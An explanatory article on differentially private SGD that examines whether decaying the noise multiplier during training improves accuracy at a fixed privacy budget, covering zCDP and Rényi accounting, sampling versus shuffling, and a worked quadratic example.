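# Decaying noise in DP-SGD: does shrinking the noise during training improve accuracy at a fixed privacy budget?

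## What is DP-SGD, and what does a fixed privacy budget mean?

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a machine-learning model on sensitive records, such as medical files or private messages, while limiting what the model can reveal about any one record. It modifies ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which is used to train most neural networks. At each step, the ordinary method takes a small batch of examples, computes how the model's error on them would change with each parameter (the gradient), and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. DP-SGD also caps each example's contribution to a step and adds random noise to the total. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, call it the dominant approach to private training, and the main software libraries for private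 learning, including Opacus and TensorFlow Privacy, support it.

The noise protects the records but also makes the model less accurate. The usual recipe adds the same amount of noise at every step. An alternative adds more noise early in training and less later, while keeping the total privacy loss the same. A fair comparison requires a measure of privacy loss and a rule for adding it up across steps.

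### Differential privacy

Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and returns an output, here a trained model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, so the inequality means that one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small slack δ. Practitioners usually set δ below one over the number of records. Smaller ε means stronger privacy. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. The guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the training method, has the model's parameters and controls all the other records.

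In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) gave DP-SGD its standard form for neural networks and measured how much it reduces accuracy. Their small network for recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) classified 98.3% of test images correctly when trained without privacy protection. With δ = 10⁻⁵, its accuracy was 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5.

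Researchers define "neighbouring" datasets in more than one way. Under the add-or-remove convention, D′ is D with one record added or removed. Abadi and colleagues used this convention, as do most implementations, according to *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan and Honkela, 2025). Under the replace-one convention, D′ is D with one record replaced by another. This is the default in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) rates a replace-one guarantee as roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε. Pradhan and Honkela built attacks that try to infer an attribute of a record, such as its label, and measured more leakage than the add-or-remove ε permits, though no more than the replace-one ε does. Values of ε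 are therefore comparable only under the same convention. The text below uses add-or-remove unless it states otherwise.

### One step of DP-SGD

Let θ_t be the model's parameters at step t, N the number of records and B the intended batch size. A step runs as follows.

1. Sample a batch by picking each record independently with probability q = B/N.
2. Compute the gradient g_i of the loss for each record i in the batch separately, and clip it: replace g_i by g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C). A gradient of norm C or less stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to norm C.
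3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ_t C, drawn independently for each coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by B, which gives the noisy average gradient g̃_t.
6. Update the parameters: θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t g̃_t, where η_t is the learning rate.

Clipping is necessary because nothing else limits the size of a single record's gradient. Once every gradient has norm at most C, adding or removing one record moves the sum in step 3 by at most C. This maximum shift is the sensitivity of the sum, and the noise has to be large enough to hide it. However, if C is too small, the clipped sum can point in a quite different direction from the true gradient. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C near the median norm of the unclipped gradients.

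The noise added to each coordinate of the summed gradient has standard deviation σ_t C, where C is the clipping threshold, which limits the length of each example's gradient, and σ_t is the noise multiplier, the ratio of the noise to C. With C = 4, σ_t = 8 and a batch of 600, the standard deviation is 32 on the sum and about 0.053 on the average gradient. Halving either C or σ_t reduces the 32 to 16. Halving C doesn't weaken privacy, because it also halves the most any one example can contribute to the sum, but it clips the gradients harder. Halving σ_t leaves the clipping unchanged but weakens the privacy of that step. For a privacy budget, the noise schedule is therefore the list of multipliers σ_t, regardless of how C changes.

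Papers also scale σ differently. *When to Spend Privacy* (Biccari and Song, 2026) uses replace-one neighbours, where the sum can change by up to 2C, and defines σ relative to 2C. A multiplier of 4 in that paper is therefore a multiplier of 8 in the notation above.

### How the cost of many steps adds up

A training run consists of thousands of noisy steps, and each one releases a little information. These releases are awkward to add up under the (ε, δ) definition, so many papers on noise schedules use zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which Bun and Steinke (2016) introduced in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. It bounds a mechanism's privacy loss with one number, ρ. A mechanism M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbours D and D′ and all orders α > 1, the Rényi divergence of order α between the distributions of M(D) and M(D′) is at most ρα. The Rényi divergence measures how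 far apart two probability distributions are, and a larger α gives more weight to the outputs that distinguish them best.

This definition fits Gaussian noise exactly. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation s, whose means lie a distance Δ apart, the divergence of order α is αΔ²/(2s²). In one DP-SGD step the shift is at most Δ = C and the noise has s = σ_t C. The threshold cancels, and the step satisfies zCDP with

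ρ_t = 1/(2σ_t²).

This is the step's charge against the privacy budget. It depends only on the noise multiplier, and halving the multiplier quadruples it. The formula leaves out subsampling amplification, the reduction in privacy loss that comes from drawing each batch at random and keeping the draw secret.

Bun and Steinke prove that if one mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP and another satisfies ρ′-zCDP, releasing both outputs satisfies (ρ + ρ′)-zCDP. For a run of T steps that each use all the data, the total is therefore ρ = ρ_1 + … + ρ_T, where the ρ_t can differ from step to step.

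To return to ε and δ, consider the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the observed output under D and under D′. A ρ-zCDP guarantee keeps this quantity at least as concentrated as a Gaussian variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so the probability that it exceeds ρ + λ is at most e^(−λ²/(4ρ)). Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for λ gives the conversion

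ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The conversion from ρ to ε holds for every δ. Solving it for ρ gives the total budget allowed by a target ε and δ: √ρ = √(ε + ln(1/δ)) − √(ln(1/δ)). For example, a target of ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ allows a total of ρ ≈ 0.080.

Any computation on a private output that does not use the data again is post-processing, and it uses none of the privacy budget. Steps 5 and 6 above are post-processing, as is any momentum or averaging applied to the noisy gradients. The learning rate can therefore change without affecting the privacy guarantee, because it rescales signal and noise together after the noise is added. Releasing only the last model is also post-processing. Biccari and Song's version of the guarantee covers the release of every intermediate model at the same ρ as releasing only the final one.

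### A worked budget

A privacy budget is the largest total privacy loss that the data owner permits for the whole run. *Dynamic Privacy Budget Allocation Improves Data Efficiency of Differentially Private Gradient Descent* (Hong, Wang and Zhou, 2022) defines it this way and, like other papers, states it as a total in zCDP.

The baseline run in Yu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Model Publishing for Deep Learning*, shows how the arithmetic goes. It trains on the 60,000 MNIST images in batches of 600, with σ = 8 throughout, for 100 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the data, here 100 steps. Yu and colleagues do not sample each batch afresh. They shuffle the images and cut them into disjoint batches, as most deep-learning software does, so each image enters exactly one step per epoch. They prove that an epoch then costs as much as its most expensive step, and with equal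 noise inside an epoch this means one charge per epoch:

ρ = 100 · 1/(2 · 8²) = 100/128 = 0.78125.

At δ = 10⁻⁵, where ln(1/δ) ≈ 11.51, the conversion gives ε = 0.78 + 2√(0.78125 · 11.51) ≈ 0.78 + 6.00 = 6.78. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the same run has ε ≈ 7.35.

This figure depends heavily on both conventions. Charging all 10,000 steps separately would give ρ = 78.125 and ε ≈ 138, which is not a useful guarantee. Under replace-one neighbours, the same noise has to hide a shift of 2C, so each charge is four times as large, giving a total ρ of 3.125 and ε ≈ 15.1.

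Any list of noise multipliers whose charges sum to 0.78125 uses up the budget and gives the same privacy guarantee. For example, a simple two-phase decaying schedule could use σ = 10 for the first 50 epochs, at a charge of 0.005 each, which uses 0.25 of the budget. The remaining 0.53125, spread evenly over the other 50 epochs, allows a charge of 0.010625 each, which corresponds to σ ≈ 6.86. The table compares this schedule with others, all with one charge per epoch.

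| Schedule | Epochs | Noise multiplier | Total ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 8 throughout | 0.781 |
| Falling, two phases | 100 | 10, then 6.86 | 0.781 |
| Rising, two phases | 100 | 6.86, then 10 | 0.781 |
| Constant, shorter run | 50 | 5.66 throughout | 0.781 |
| Exponential decay | 71 | from 10 down to 4.97, falling about 1% per epoch | 0.776 |

The exponential schedule stops at 71 epochs because one more would exceed the budget.

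A fixed privacy budget limits the sum of 1/σ_t², not the average of σ_t. A schedule with σ = 10 for 50 epochs and σ = 6 for the next 50 has an average multiplier of 8, but its privacy loss is 0.944, or ε ≈ 7.54, which is higher than for constant σ = 8. Lowering σ from 8 to 6 increases the privacy loss by more than raising it from 8 to 10 reduces it. A decaying schedule therefore always adds more noise overall than a constant one with the same length and budget. If the first phase uses σ = 10, the second needs σ ≈ 6.86 to match the budget of constant σ = 8, and the average of σ_t² is then 73.5, against 64 for constant noise. Decay can help only if noise added early harms the final model less than noise added late, and by enough to outweigh this increase.

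The shorter constant run in the table has less noise at every step than the 100-epoch baseline, without any decay. So if a decaying schedule of 50 epochs beats a constant schedule of 100, the shorter training may be the reason. Comparing schedules with the same privacy budget and the same number of steps removes this doubt. The question is then whether a schedule whose noise falls over time gives a more accurate final model than one whose noise stays constant.

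### Where the idea came from

Abadi and colleagues' algorithm allowed C and σ to vary with the step number, but they reported results with both held constant, and their first experiments with decreasing noise brought no significant improvement. Lee and Kifer (2018), in *Concentrated Differentially Private Gradient Descent with Adaptive per-Iteration Privacy Budget*, objected to the common practice of fixing the number of steps in advance and giving each an equal share of the budget. They argued that gradients are large at the start and tolerate a rough measurement, but are small near the optimum and need an accurate one. Their algorithm chooses each step's share during training. Yu and colleagues applied a simpler version of the idea to neural networks, using decay functions fixed before training. They lowered the noise multiplier with four schedules already used for the learning rate (time-based,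 exponential, step and polynomial decay). They also proposed a fifth schedule, which lowers the noise whenever accuracy on a public validation set stops improving.

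## Does the privacy guarantee still hold if the noise changes from step to step?

The guarantee still holds if the trainer chooses the noise multipliers σ_t without looking at the private data and the privacy accounting uses the multiplier actually applied at each step. Biccari and Song prove that the total zCDP privacy loss of such a run is at most the sum of 1/(2σ_t²) over all steps, however the σ_t vary.

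The proof bounds the privacy loss one step at a time. Suppose an observer has seen every model up to step t and knows which records are in the next batch. For this observer, the current parameters θ_t are fixed, and the only randomness left in the step is its fresh Gaussian noise. Clipping limits the effect of one record on the summed gradient at every possible θ_t, including the one the noisy run reached. The step therefore uses at most 1/(2σ_t²) of the zCDP budget. The addition rule for zCDP allows each computation to depend on earlier results, so these amounts add up across steps. Nothing in the proof requires σ_t to match the noise at any other step. The proof also covers a schedule that the trainer draws at random, as long as the draw doesn't depend on the private records. A schedule that depends on those records uses additional privacy budget.

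In practice, most accounting gets a tighter bound than the simple sum of per-step privacy losses by using the fact that batches are random, and some uses the fact that only the final model is released.

### Credit for secret random batches

Biccari and Song treat the batches as public. Standard DP-SGD analysis keeps them secret and assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record is drawn independently with probability q, as in step 1 of the algorithm above. A record outside the batch has no effect on that step, and an observer doesn't know which steps used the record. This can make ε much smaller. For 400 epochs at σ = 6 and q = 0.01, with δ = 10⁻⁵, Yu and colleagues calculate ε = 21.5 for shuffled batches and ε = 1.67 for randomly sampled ones.

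Keeping the batch secret reduces privacy loss less when a step has less noise. According to *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023), a step with privacy loss ε on a known batch has a loss of roughly ln(1 − q + q·e^ε) on a secret one. With q = 0.01, a loss of 0.1 falls to about 0.001, close to the full hundredfold reduction. A loss of 1 falls to 0.017, 5 to 0.91, and 10 only to 5.4. When the noise is low, the output itself reveals whether the record was in the batch, so keeping the batch secret helps little. A decaying schedule moves privacy loss into these low-noise steps.

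Plain zCDP cannot account for the privacy gained from sampling. Its bound has to hold at every order α, including the high orders, where rare and revealing outputs count most. Sampling at rate q reduces the probability of those outputs to no less than q times its original value. Yu and colleagues show that the divergence of the sampled step exceeds that of the unsampled step plus (α/(α − 1))·ln q. As α grows, this correction approaches ln q while the unsampled divergence keeps growing, so no value smaller than the original ρ satisfies the definition. In their numerical results for q = 0.01 and σ = 4, the divergence stays near zero up to order 147 and then climbs at the unsampled rate.

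### Accountants for sampled steps with different noise

Since the trouble lies at high orders, one remedy is to stop asking for a single number. Rényi accounting, which includes the moments accountant that Abadi and colleagues used for DP-SGD, keeps the whole curve. Let R_t(α) be the divergence of step t at order α. At each order the steps add, whatever their noise levels, and the accountant then picks the order that gives the smallest ε:

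ε = min over α of [ R_1(α) + … + R_T(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) ].

Yu and colleagues use a simplified version that bounds each step's divergence by α·q²/σ_t², but only for orders α up to σ_t²·ln(1/(qσ_t)) + 1. When the noise varies, the sum of these bounds is valid only up to the smallest of these limits, which comes from the least noisy step. At q = 0.01, a single step with σ = 1 limits the order to about 5.6. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the term ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) is then at least 2.5, so this method cannot certify an ε below 2.5 even if all the other steps are very noisy.

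The expression q²/σ² also comes from a derivation that omits a term, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version of their paper. They checked the bound numerically over a wide range of settings and recommend the moments accountant where a proof is needed. At order 2, the exact divergence is ln(1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). For small q and σ = 1, this is about 1.72q², and the bound is 2q². At σ = 0.6, the exact value rises to about 15.1q², but the bound is only 5.6q². The two are equal near σ = 0.89, so the bound understates the privacy loss of any schedule that decays much below that.

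Truncated zCDP has two parameters, ρ and ω, and requires the divergence of order α to be at most ρα only for orders below ω. *Auto DP-SGD* (Chilukoti, Hossen and colleagues, 2023) uses it to account for noise that decays after every epoch. Across steps with different parameters, the ρ values add and the smallest ω applies. Sampling a fraction q of the records turns ρ into 13q²ρ and sets ω to ln(1/q)/(4ρ). The lemma behind this requires ρ ≤ 0.1, which means σ ≥ 2.24, so it doesn't cover schedules that end with less noise. The factor 13 also makes the bound loose, because the true value for a very noisy sampled step is close to q²ρ.

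Numerical accountants avoid most of this slack. For one sampled step, the worst case is distinguishing N(0, σ_t²), which the observer sees if the record is absent, from the mixture (1 − q_t)·N(0, σ_t²) + q_t·N(1, σ_t²), which the observer sees if it is present. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at the observed value, and its distribution is called the step's privacy loss distribution. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) state in *Scalable DP-SGD* that if one pair of distributions covers the worst case for one mechanism and another pair does so for a second, the products of the pairs cover the two mechanisms together. Applying this rule across the whole run makes the total loss a sum of independent terms, one per step. The accountant computes the distribution of that sum numerically and uses it to find δ for any chosen ε. The rule doesn't require the pairs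 to be equal, so each step can have its own σ_t and q_t.

The choice of accountant can affect accuracy more than the schedule does. Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Differential-Privacy Preserving SGD*, trained a small image network on MNIST at ε = 0.4 with noise levels set by different accountants. Decaying noise reached 10.3% accuracy, about the level of random guessing, under zCDP accounting that ignored the privacy gained from sampling. It reached 26.9% under truncated zCDP. Constant noise under a much less conservative formula reached 91.2%. Comparing schedules under different accountants therefore reveals very little about the effect of decay.

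### What a low-noise step costs

The less conservative formula comes from a central limit theorem. Earlier work had derived it for constant noise, and Du and colleagues extended it to noise that changes at every step. It describes the whole run by one number, μ, which means that detecting a record from the run is about as hard as telling a draw from N(0, 1) apart from a draw from N(μ, 1). In terms of noise multipliers,

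μ² = q² · Σ_t (e^(1/σ_t²) − 1).

The expression in brackets has a concrete meaning. Let L be the density of N(1, σ²) divided by the density of N(0, σ²) at the observed value. If the record is absent, L has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1. Sampling replaces L by 1 + q(L − 1), and the logarithm of this is close to q(L − 1) when q is small. Thousands of such terms add up to something close to a normal variable, whose variance is μ². The result is exact in the limit where the number of steps T grows and q√T stays constant. To convert μ to the usual guarantee, with Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, use

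δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For large σ, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is almost equal to 1/σ², so the privacy loss per step follows the same pattern with or without sampling. The two patterns diverge for σ below about 1. The table gives the privacy loss of one step relative to a step with σ = 1.

| Noise multiplier | Relative cost, known batch | Relative cost, secret random batch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
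| 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 2.78 | 8.78 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 31.2 |

A run with σ = 1.5 in the first half of its steps and σ = 0.6 in the second half uses more privacy budget than a run of the same length with σ = 1 throughout. Averaging each half's budget use per step, relative to σ = 1, gives (0.44 + 2.78)/2 ≈ 1.6 times the budget on known batches and (0.33 + 8.78)/2 ≈ 4.6 times on secret random batches. With 10,000 steps, q = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives μ = 0.66 and ε ≈ 2.7 for the constant run, and μ = 1.40 and ε ≈ 6.5 for the decaying one.

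To match the budget of the constant run, the second half needs σ above 0.6. If the first half stays at σ = 1.5, the second half can drop to σ ≈ 0.80 under the unsampled rule, but only to σ ≈ 0.86 under the sampled rule. Sampling therefore limits how far the noise can fall, which also changes the shape of the best schedule. The difference between the two rules is negligible at high noise. For the schedule from the worked budget above, with σ = 10 and then 6.86, the formula gives a total within 0.1% of the total for constant σ = 8.

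The formula is an approximation, and Du and colleagues note that it may understate the true privacy loss, which would make the guarantee look stronger than it is, while Rényi accounting overstates the loss. Du and colleagues computed both curves for their own decaying schedule and found them close together, especially for strong privacy, so the true loss lies in a narrow range. Chilukoti and colleagues nevertheless criticise them for underestimating the budget.

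The error is likely to be worst at low-noise steps. At σ = 0.6, about half of the variance in the formula comes from noise values more than 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. These occur only about twice in 5,000 steps, and a normal approximation is unreliable when it depends on so few events. If a study sets the noise of both runs with this formula, the decaying run may have a slightly larger true ε than the constant one. Recomputing ε for both runs with a numerical accountant would show whether it does. Du and colleagues considered exact accounting, but thought that finding a separate noise level for every step would be too complicated. For a family of schedules with one free parameter, such as the starting noise, a simple search over that parameter is enough.

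### Shuffled batches are not random samples

The worked budget above follows Yu and colleagues in counting each shuffled epoch's privacy loss as the largest loss among its steps. Their conference paper gave the average of the steps' losses, but the revised version corrects this to the maximum because a record may land in the least noisy batch, and the guarantee has to hold for that record too.

The correction didn't affect the paper's experiments, which kept the noise constant within each epoch, but it matters for a schedule that decays at every step. If σ falls linearly from 10 to 5 during one epoch, the average privacy loss per step is about 0.01 and the maximum is 0.02, so the uncorrected rule understates the epoch's privacy loss by half. Lowering the noise only between epochs avoids the problem.

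Yu and colleagues' rule accounts for the batches being disjoint but not for the order of the shuffle being secret. Many implementations shuffle the data but report the ε for Poisson sampling, which can be far too low. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) measured the gap in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* for one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶. With σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling but above 10.99 for shuffling. Processing the data in a fixed, known order gives about 11.00, so shuffling adds almost no privacy in this case. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

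Shuffling can leak the target's position through the other records. Suppose an adversary makes every other record contribute −1 to its batch's sum. In a shuffled epoch with batches of b records, every batch without the target sums to exactly −b before noise. The target's batch sums to −b + 2 if the target contributes +1, and to −b + 1 if it contributes zero. With little noise, the adversary can find the odd batch, so the secret position no longer protects the record. Under Poisson sampling, records enter batches independently, so the other records give no information about which batches contain the target. The gap between shuffling and Poisson sampling is widest at low noise, which is where a decaying schedule ends.

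In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to several epochs and found that the gap persists even with a new shuffle in each epoch. Their results are lower bounds on the privacy loss, and they left a tight upper bound for shuffling as an open problem. They also trained models to predict clicks on 46 million advertising records. At the same σ, shuffled and Poisson-sampled training performed about equally well. When each met the same ε under its own accounting, Poisson sampling did better at small ε and shuffling did slightly better at large ε, where shuffling needs less noise. Shuffling therefore did little harm to accuracy, but a guarantee computed for Poisson sampling can understate the privacy loss of shuffled training.

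*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes the practice as common among state-of-the-art implementations, and Ertan and van Dijk wrote in 2026 that most practical implementations still follow it. They also prove that in one shuffled epoch of M steps, a noise multiplier below 1/√(2 ln M) rules out strong privacy. For M = 10,000 the threshold is 0.23, and a single epoch below it has an ε of at least about 0.98 for any small δ. The proof assumes constant noise within the epoch, but the result also limits decay between epochs, because extra noise in other epochs cannot undo the privacy loss from one epoch. The same limit applies to Poisson sampling up to a constant factor.

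Recent work favours random allocation, which is nearly as convenient as shuffling and much easier to analyse. It assigns each record independently to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps, for example one step per epoch. According to *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026), its privacy guarantee is slightly better than that of Poisson sampling with the same noise and expected batch size in nearly all settings. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) derives random allocation as the optimal sampling scheme in the limit of very low noise.

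Random allocation needs its own rule for varying noise because it ties together all the steps among which a record is placed, and the standard analysis assumes the same pair of distributions at each of them. Under Poisson sampling, each step is a separate mechanism (*Counting on Dummies*, 2026), so each can have its own σ. For random allocation, *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) gives closed-form bounds for constant noise, which require σ ≥ √(3/ln M), or 0.57 for M = 10,000. In the limit of many steps per epoch and many epochs, the bounds take the same form as the central-limit formula, including the term e^(1/σ²) − 1. The paper also gives a counterexample showing that the same worst-case argument fails for ordinary shuffling.

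Each epoch draws a fresh allocation, so the privacy losses of different epochs compose, and the noise can decrease between epochs. If the noise also decreases within an epoch, computing the whole epoch's privacy loss with its lowest σ is still valid, because a step with more noise is equivalent to a step with less noise followed by extra noise.

### What the software accepts

The main libraries can handle a changing noise multiplier σ. Opacus includes schedulers that lower σ exponentially, in steps or by a user-supplied function. Its Rényi and numerical accountants record σ and the sampling rate at each step and use them to compute the total privacy loss, but its central-limit accountant stops with an error if σ changes. Google's dp_accounting library represents a run as a list of events, each with its own σ and sampling rate, and can compute the total privacy loss with Rényi accounting or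 privacy loss distributions.

A privacy accountant cannot check how the training code forms its batches. Opacus has an option for Poisson sampling, but according to Chua and colleagues in *Scalable DP-SGD*, it works well only for datasets with fast random access, such as those that fit in memory. TensorFlow Privacy includes a reminder that its privacy statement assumes Poisson sampling.

Varying batch sizes are also awkward for hardware designed for inputs of a fixed shape. Chua and colleagues therefore set a maximum batch size, discard random records from batches that exceed it, and fill smaller ones with dummy records of weight zero. This increases δ by at most T(1 + e^ε) times the probability that a batch exceeds the maximum, which is negligible if the maximum is well above the average batch size. The correction depends only on batch sizes, so it also applies to decaying noise.

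### Releasing only the final model

Every accountant described so far bounds the privacy loss from releasing the full sequence of noisy gradients, although many trainers publish only the final model. Biccari and Song point out that the summed bound may be larger than necessary for that final release. For some loss functions it is far too large, because noise from later steps hides what earlier steps revealed. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues introduced this effect, called privacy amplification by iteration, in 2018 for convex loss functions, which have no local minima apart from the global one.

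A small example shows what happens to the accounting. Take a model with one parameter and a quadratic loss, trained on the full dataset at every step with a constant learning rate. Each update multiplies any earlier disturbance by a factor c below 1, so a disturbance at step t reaches the final model with weight w_t = c^(T−t). One record can shift each summed gradient by at most C. Measured in units of C times the learning rate and divided by the batch size, its total effect on the final model is at most Σ w_t, and the noise in the final model has variance Σ w_t²σ_t². The cost of releasing only that model is therefore

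ρ_final = (Σ w_t)² / (2 Σ w_t²σ_t²).

With c = 0.95 and 100 steps at constant σ = 8, the per-step ρ values sum to 0.78, but ρ_final is only 0.30. At δ = 10⁻⁵, these give ε ≈ 6.8 and ε ≈ 4.0, so the sum greatly overstates the constant run's privacy loss.

Decaying the noise removes this hidden margin. Noise added late in training has the largest weights in the final model, so it does most of the masking, and a decaying schedule adds less of it. Suppose the noise variance falls by 5% per step, taking σ from about 45 to about 3.6, and the per-step privacy losses still sum to 0.78. Then ρ_final is also 0.78, so keeping the intermediate models secret adds no protection.

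The noise variance in the final model, Σ w_t²σ_t², is also the denominator of ρ_final, so in this example two schedules with the same ρ_final have the same noise in the final model. When the accountant sums the privacy loss over all steps for both runs, the decaying schedule ends with 2.6 times less noise variance than constant σ = 8. But if the accountant counts only the final model's privacy loss, constant noise could drop to σ ≈ 4.97 at the same privacy loss of 0.78, and decay has no advantage.

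This objection applies to convex models such as logistic regression. For smooth convex losses over a bounded set of parameters, Altschuler and Talwar proved in 2022 that the privacy loss of the final model stops growing after a certain number of steps, so summing the privacy loss over a long run with constant noise can greatly overstate it. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so this proof doesn't cover them. *Scalable DP-SGD*, by Chua and colleagues, cites a 2024 result by Annamalai that, under Poisson sampling, releasing only the final model gives no better guarantee in general than releasing every noisy gradient. Without further assumptions about the loss function, the privacy analysis of a neural network trained with DP-SGD therefore has to count the full composed privacy loss of its steps, and a better accountant cannot always prove a stronger guarantee for a run with constant noise.

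## Why would noise late in training do more harm than noise early on?

Researchers give two reasons. Lee and Kifer made the signal-to-noise argument, which is that gradients shrink near a minimum of the loss but constant noise does not, so late updates are mostly noise. The contraction argument is that later steps of gradient descent partly undo the noise from an early step, but no steps follow the last one to undo its noise. Papers often present the two arguments together, but only the contraction argument determines how to divide a privacy budget between steps.

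### Gradients shrink and constant noise does not

Lee and Kifer illustrate the signal-to-noise argument with a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) trained on census data with constant noise. Over ten steps, the norm of the true gradient fell from 0.726 to 0.052 while the typical norm of the noise stayed at 0.501, so the noise started out smaller than the gradient and ended up about ten times larger. The loss still fell at every step, from 0.693 to 0.375 overall, but the first step lowered it by 0.157 and the last by only 0.003.

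A standard inequality explains why a step can help when the noise is so much larger than the gradient. Suppose the loss is M-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. Let g be the true gradient and n the noise on the average gradient. With learning rate η, the expected change in the loss from one step is at most

−η(1 − ηM/2)·‖g‖² + (η²M/2)·E‖n‖².

The noise has mean zero, so it does harm only through the second term, which contains η². If ηM = 1, noise as large as the gradient cancels the guaranteed progress. If ηM = 0.02, the noise has to be about ten times as large as the gradient to do so.

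The second term doesn't contain the gradient, so by this measure a given amount of noise does the same immediate harm at a steep point early in training as at a flat point near the end. The progress shrinks as the gradient does, so a run with constant noise stalls once the two terms cancel. The trainer can then reduce the noise, reduce the learning rate or stop. The signal-to-noise argument explains why training with constant noise stalls, but it doesn't show that moving noise from late steps to early ones is the best remedy.

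Kiani, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning With Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending*, give a related argument for federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. According to earlier work they cite, networks first learn coarse features, which tolerate noise, and later learn fine features, which need a cleaner signal. In their method, a client saves privacy budget by taking part less often in the early rounds. This idea about features helps motivate the method, but their proofs don't depend on it.

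It is also unclear how much gradients shrink under DP-SGD. *DC-SGD* (2025) reports that average gradient norms typically fall during ordinary training, based on measurements of ResNet18, an image network. As norms fall, a clipping threshold that suited the start of training clips almost nothing and leads to more noise than necessary. But Du and colleagues trained on MNIST at ε = 0.4 with constant noise and found that gradient norms grew for a period. *Inference and Interference* (2023) found larger gradient norms under DP-SGD than under ordinary training, and attributed the difference to both clipping and noise.

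These measurements don't settle the signal-to-noise question, because the signal in a DP-SGD step is the average of the clipped gradients, and that average can shrink even when the individual norms grow. At a minimum of the total loss, the gradients of single examples cancel, but each can still be large.

### Early noise fades and late noise stays

The contraction argument is exact for the one-parameter quadratic model used above to account for releasing only the final model. Let the best value of θ be 0 and let h be the curvature of the loss, so the gradient is hθ, and let C be high enough that no gradient exceeds it. With a constant learning rate η and all N records in every batch, each step multiplies θ by r = 1 − ηh (the factor called c above) and adds noise with standard deviation ησ_tC/N. The expected squared error after T steps is

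r^(2T)·θ_1² + Σ a_t σ_t², with a_t = (ηC/N)²·r^(2(T−t)).

The first term is what remains of the starting error. In the second, a_t is the influence of step t, meaning how much a unit of noise variance at that step raises the final error. With r = 0.9, noise added ten steps before the end has 12% of the influence of noise added at the last step, and noise added 40 steps before the end has 0.02%.

The best way to divide the budget follows from these influences. A step with charge ρ_t has σ_t² = 1/(2ρ_t), so the noise error is half the sum of a_t/ρ_t, and the charges must add up to the budget ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

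(Σ √a_t)² = (Σ √(a_t/ρ_t)·√ρ_t)² ≤ (Σ a_t/ρ_t)·(Σ ρ_t) = ρ·Σ a_t/ρ_t.

The noise error is therefore at least (Σ √a_t)²/(2ρ). It reaches this minimum only when each step's share of the privacy budget, ρ_t, is proportional to √a_t. A step with four times the influence of another should get twice as much of the budget, which gives it half the noise variance.

In the quadratic example, √a_t is proportional to r^(T−t), so the best charge grows by a factor of 1/r at each step. The noise variance σ_t² is multiplied by r at each step, and the noise multiplier by √r. Without noise, the gradient is multiplied by r, so it shrinks faster than the noise multiplier, and the signal-to-noise ratio gets worse over time even under the best schedule. The starting value θ_1 doesn't appear in a_t, so the size of the gradients affects how many steps are worth taking but not the best schedule for a given number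 of steps.

### What decay gains in the quadratic example

Let the starting squared error be 1, and let K be the squared error that a single step would add if it used the whole budget, K = (ηC/N)²/(2ρ). With constant noise, the final error is

r^(2T) + K·T·(1 − r^(2T))/(1 − r²),

and with the best decaying noise it is

r^(2T) + K·((1 − r^T)/(1 − r))².

With K = 10⁻⁴ and r = 0.9, constant noise over 50 steps gives an error of 0.0263, while the best decaying schedule reaches its lowest error, 0.0099, at 44 steps. This comparison overstates the benefit of decay because 50 steps is too long for constant noise, which does best at 28 steps, with an error of 0.0174. More than half of the fall from 0.0263 to 0.0099 therefore comes from training for fewer steps, and decay accounts for the rest. When both run for 28 steps, decay lowers the error from 0.0174 to 0.0117.

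The 44-step schedule gives 0.1% of the privacy budget to the first step, 10% to the last step, and 66% to the last ten steps combined. For the total of ρ = 0.78125 in the worked budget above, the noise multiplier σ would fall from about 24 to 2.5, while constant noise over the same 44 steps would have σ ≈ 5.3.

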